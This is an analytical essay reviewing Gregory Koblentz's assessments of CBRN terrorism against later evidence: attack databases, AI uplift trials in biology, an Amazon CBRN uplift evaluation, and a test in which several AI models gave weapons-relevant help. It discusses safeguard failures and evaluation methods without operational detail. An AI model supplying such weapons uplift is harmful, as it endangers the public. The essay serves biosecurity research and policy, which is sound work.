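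In 2016 he had told the Council that data analysis could improve export controls, and the cheminformatics work put a version of that idea into practice. Better lists mostly help customs officers and honest companies, who are already trying to follow the rules. They do less to stop a criminal from obtaining a substance outside legal trade. Also in 2020, Koblentz and 17 co-authors published an article on the security benefits of working out who engineered an organism. Such methods could help investigators after an attack and might deter an attacker who fears being caught.

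### Did COVID-19 make bioterrorism more likely?

In July 2020 Koblentz took up the old question of motive in a public lecture on whether COVID-19 would inspire bioterrorism or biological warfare. His own school, the Schar School, opened its notice of the lecture, *Sample Class* (2020), by asserting that few people in the biodefence industry doubted that the crisis was inspiring new interest in bioweapons, but Koblentz had phrased the lecture's title as a question.

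Koblentz kept returning to the question of how the pandemic would affect bioterrorism. His curriculum vitae lists a roundtable with the State Department's counterterrorism bureau in August 2020 and a talk that October subtitled "Catalyst or Complication?" He and Stevie Kiesel used the same phrase in the title of their July 2021 article in *Studies in Conflict and Terrorism*. The pandemic would be a catalyst if it drew terrorists towards biological weapons, and a complication if it put them off or made their work harder.

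Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek (2022) considered the same question in *Going Viral* and concluded that the pandemic had probably changed little. They thought it might encourage apocalyptic cults and some radical environmentalists, far-right groups and Islamist extremists, but that most other terrorist groups were more likely to lose interest. They also found that some terrorists had made modest gains in relevant capabilities, while governments had learned lessons that could reduce the harm from a future attack.

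One apocalyptic cult with the money and scientists that Aum Shinrikyo had would matter more than many nationalist groups that decide a disease is too hard to control, so counting groups can be a misleading way to judge the threat. The worst case could become more likely even if the average terrorist became less interested in biological weapons.

### Koblentz on AI

Koblentz's curriculum vitae, which runs to late 2021, lists no publication whose title mentions AI, and AI was not one of the five technologies in his 2016 speech. Six searches by name found no statement by him on AI and weapons from 2023 to 2026, but they did not cover testimony, so he may have spoken on the subject elsewhere. This evidence does not show whether AI has changed his view of what terrorists can do.

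Koblentz edits the Pandora Report, a newsletter that covers AI, but the items found there report other people's work. In the spring of 2026 it summarized a publication by Miranda Smith, a graduate of his programme, with Kolja Brockmann and Mark Bromley. They saw risks in AI but also uses for it in laboratory oversight and export controls. That September the Pandora Report (2026) described an article by his colleague Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubts that AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons as much as is assumed in many assessments. Koblentz appeared in the next week's Pandora Report (2026) as the moderator of a briefing on Syria's chemical weapons.

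His older arguments could support either a worried or a sceptical view of AI. His 2016 remarks on deskilling might lead a reader to expect AI to replace expertise that attackers used to need. In his 2017 article, he argued that dangerous skills would spread among people doing advanced laboratory work, so a reader might look first at whether AI increases the number of those people.

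## Has the evidence since 2020 borne the assessment out?

Koblentz described what new technologies might let terrorists do. Looking at what terrorists have done is one way to check such a claim, and testing how much the tools help is another. The results can differ, because a weapon may become easier to make without anyone trying to make it.

### What terrorists have done

The best public count comes from a University of Maryland database of CBRN plots and attacks by non-state actors, most of them ideologically motivated. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to June 2024. That is 76 more than Ackerman and Jacome found in Maryland data ending in 2016, but not all 76 are new, because the researchers also added older cases they had missed.

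The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has mostly fallen since about 2000. No year after 2017 has had more than ten. Every attack recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. The last radiological attack or attempt was in 2009, and every biological attack or attempt in the database since 2011 has involved a toxin, a poison made by a living thing.

More than half of the 593 events never got as far as an attempted attack. The other 284 events killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about 16 a year. Binder knows of deaths from the CBRN agent itself in only 65 of those 284 events, or 23 percent (the report misprints this as 31.3 percent).

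None of this suggests that the barriers have collapsed, but a quiet period is weak evidence when attacks are rare. If attacks happen at random at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/t. The database records no biological attacks with agents other than toxins from 2012 to June 2024. Those 12.5 years rule out a rate much above one attack every four years, but the 4.5 years from January 2020 rule out only a rate above about two attacks every three years. New technology could have doubled the true rate since 2020 without these data showing it. The database also relies on public sources, which often report plots late.

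As the total has fallen, who carries out the attacks has also changed. At least 43 percent of the attacks happened in or around an active insurgency, and Binder finds that insurgents' use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. Insurgents often have more money than terrorist cells and a safer place to work. Most other attackers have little skill in chemistry or biology. Sophisticated biological work is extremely rare, and Binder finds it only in crimes involving insiders.

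Terrorists have remained interested in these weapons since the period covered by the Maryland data. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that Indian police in Gujarat arrested a doctor in 2025 who was linked to Islamic State's Afghan affiliate and was carrying material for making ricin. The doctor's education is worrying, but ricin is an old choice, and terrorists have a long record of failing with it.

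There is now also some evidence of how militants use AI. In a study that came out in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University spoke with 27 people who had once belonged to Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. According to Bergen's summary, they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had trained them in person to use it. None of this involved CBRN weapons. Twenty-seven former members can't represent the whole movement, and all of them might have been unaware of a secret weapons project. Still, it is revealing that they learned to use AI from other people when anyone can type a question into a chatbot.

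Koblentz gave no dates in his 2016 speech, so a few quiet years don't refute him, but they do count against reading it as a prediction that CBRN attacks would soon multiply. His claim that new technology spreads quickly has held up well, and Boko Haram's use of AI resembles other groups' earlier use of drones. Binder's finding about insiders supports the concern about disgruntled scientists that Koblentz raised when discussing horsepox. On his question about COVID-19, data up to mid-2024 show no sign that the pandemic spurred biological attacks. The totals don't show whether 3D printing or gene editing made any plot easier.

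### What AI can help people do

Koblentz's idea of deskilling is easier to test for AI than for most technologies. Researchers give the same task to two groups, one with a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and one with only the internet, and call the difference in their performance the uplift.

LLMs give novices a large uplift on biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study used eight sets of problems and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and novices with LLMs did better than them on three. The LLMs often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, so the novices weren't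 using them as well as they could have.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outscore 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. But biology also requires manual skill, and nobody knew whether the model's ability would help a beginner in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the main attempt to find out, a trial by the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks they attempted, which included growing cells and handling small volumes of liquid, together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs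 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The people who judged success did not know who was in which group.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had chosen this comparison in advance as their main measure, and it shows no benefit from AI. But with only nine successes in all, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

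Other results from the trial weakly suggest a small benefit from AI. The success rate for growing cells was 69 percent with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

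Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. This is what one would expect if a lack of tacit knowledge was holding people back, because a video shows hand movements that a chatbot's text doesn't.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered a competing explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA on paper before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed, which made the practical work look like the obstacle. But the laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people had used the wrong pieces and four more the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

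The transcripts show that the LLMs often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. Like them, I would treat the 41 percent as a high-end estimate, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest. Even so, "AI can't teach tacit knowledge" is no longer enough to explain the trial's results, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

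Amazon researchers Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report a broader study, covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model, and some planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. Experts graded the plans without knowing whether the participants had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised.

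Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second round of tests the effect no longer reached the threshold. The biological plans showed the least uplift, although most of the public argument about AI and CBRN terrorism concerns biology. Experts rated the AI's instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's in 19 percent of cases for biology and 69 percent for chemistry. Yet the chemical plans were not materially better overall than those of people using a search engine. The planners apparently needed something other than good instructions, or could already find good instructions online.

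Amazon was testing its own product. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked, and the study is better evidence about planning attacks than about the ability to carry them out.

An uplift in laboratory skill would not necessarily raise risk by the same proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future version of the Active Site trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They thought such a result would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. As in the earlier ten-step example, an attacker would still have to complete the other steps. A doubling would still be serious if the harm from one outbreak were large enough.

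Bergen reports two findings from the summer of 2026 that sound more alarming. In July the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 AI models on questions about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and one third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. In August scientists at Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens.

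The Tech Against Terrorism test measured what models produce and did not have people try to use the answers. It therefore shows that safeguards are patchy, but not how much further a terrorist would get with a model's help. The Stanford work produced real viruses, but trained scientists made them in a good laboratory.

The evidence for Koblentz's claims is mixed. The computer-based studies strongly support his deskilling claim, at least for answering questions, but the laboratory trial supports it much less. His 2017 argument about legitimate laboratories is largely untested, because all three studies of uplift recruited novices. The Stanford viruses are slight evidence for that argument, since they came from legitimate research. None of this evidence tests his claims about drones, 3D printing or the Dark Web.

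### What specialists make of it

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the programme Koblentz directs, has made the fullest case for doubting that tools matter much. She explains it in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview from about 2023 on the podcast Hear This Idea.

She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and found that knowledge was the main barrier to making biological weapons. Leading Soviet virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work at a new institute, even with experienced colleagues to train them. American scientists, who had started from nothing, told her it had taken them about two decades. She argues that people miss this barrier because they think about biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material, so people assume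 biological weapons must be easy because the materials and equipment are on sale for peaceful uses.

In her best example, one Soviet institute sent another a sample and 400 pages of documents about an anthrax weapon. The second institute failed for two years, then asked the original scientists to come and help. Even with them there, success took three more years, and the result was a different product. A chatbot's instructions seem unlikely to be enough if 400 pages from colleagues in the same programme weren't.

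She also asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. At first he said it would be easy. When she had him talk through every stage, he kept adding things they would need to know and people they would need to recruit, and he eventually admitted that it wasn't so simple. Koblentz had warned in 2011 that detail makes a scenario more convincing, but here it made the scenario less convincing, because the scientist was listing ways to fail.

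As for AI, she argues that a tool is only as dangerous as the person using it. New equipment also creates new problems, and a user without training can't tell whether the fault lies in the equipment or in their own work. Something similar happened in the Active Site trial, where some participants followed bad advice without realizing it was bad. But better models can remove errors of that kind.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak published the most direct reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in October 2026. They think the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier to novices but argue that the simplest route to causing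 harm doesn't require it.

They argue that ordinary skills are common, noting that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms. But most of those students had teachers. In the Active Site trial, where novices worked without teachers, only nine of 153 finished the core tasks in eight weeks. The stronger part of the reply is that a terrorist might settle for much less than the dependable military weapons wanted by the governments in Ouagrham-Gormley's history. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a crude attempt could kill many people, and a study of how quickly beginners learn basic laboratory skills won't settle that.

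Other sceptics focus more on motive than on skill. In October 2025 Cross and Carus argued in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that being able to make a weapon doesn't make anybody want one. They write mainly about states. About two dozen countries have had biological weapons programmes since 1900, with a peak of ten at once in the late 1970s. The number of active programmes is now historically low, although biology has advanced enormously since then. If technology drove demand, the number should have risen.

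They think that apocalyptic groups are the only non-state actors that would want to start a pandemic, and they report that exhaustive searches have found no such group today. But they also say that intelligence agencies are largely incapable of detecting small, secret biological programmes, so the failed searches are weak evidence that no such group exists. They also concede that capabilities can shape intentions. And a small group may need only a few people to agree before it starts a programme, without the ministers, budgets and military purpose that a state needs.

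Cross and Carus also called AI's effect on novice and moderately skilled actors "untested and unproven". The Active Site results came out four months later, so "untested" is out of date for novices, though "unproven" is still fair for laboratory work.

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian take a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They describe terrorists as conservative but often "capable adopters" of technology that others have already proved. Failure can expose a network or get its members killed, so most groups stay with what works. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to replace trust, money or practical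 experience.

The weakness of this argument is that terrorists' habit of waiting for technology to become cheap and reliable protects us only until it does. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and terrorists can use technology they did not invent, as Islamic State did with commercial drones. A forecast can also be right about most terrorists and still miss the few people who matter most for this kind of risk. Byman and Subrahmanian partly allow for this by making an exception for cults and nihilists, who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to lose. They also regard AI-assisted drone attacks on CBRN sites as an immediate danger, which is similar to a warning Koblentz gave in 2016.

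Bergen goes furthest, arguing that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. Most of his article is a history of exaggerated fears about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and he says that the barriers used to be too high. In Koblentz's terms, he is a pessimist about the future, though an optimist about the past. His article ends with the line from Schelling that Koblentz quoted in 2011.

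He has two main reasons for thinking that this time is different. The first is that terrorists are often well educated. In a 2006 study of 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks, he and Swati Pandey found that more than half had been to university, and that more than half of those had studied science or technology. The second is that the warnings now come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. Neither reason is much evidence about the barriers. Engineering was the most popular subject in his sample, and engineers aren't usually trained in virology. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and still failed with biological weapons. AI executives know their products well, but they have no special knowledge of what happens when a small group tries to build a weapon in secret.

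The better argument for Bergen's alarm is that models are changing quickly. If 2026 models no longer make the mistakes that held novices back in 2025, a reassuring study may be out of date by the time people read it. Bergen concedes that making new viruses is still highly complex and needs special laboratories, so his prediction depends on how long that remains true.

These arguments weaken the broadest version of Koblentz's deskilling claim, since easier tools don't remove the need for judgement, organization or motive. They weaken his argument about horsepox much less. Ouagrham-Gormley's history shows that skill passes from person to person, which is how Koblentz expected the danger to spread. Cross and Carus, along with Byman and Subrahmanian, also ask who would want such a weapon, a question Koblentz hardly addressed in his Security Council speech.
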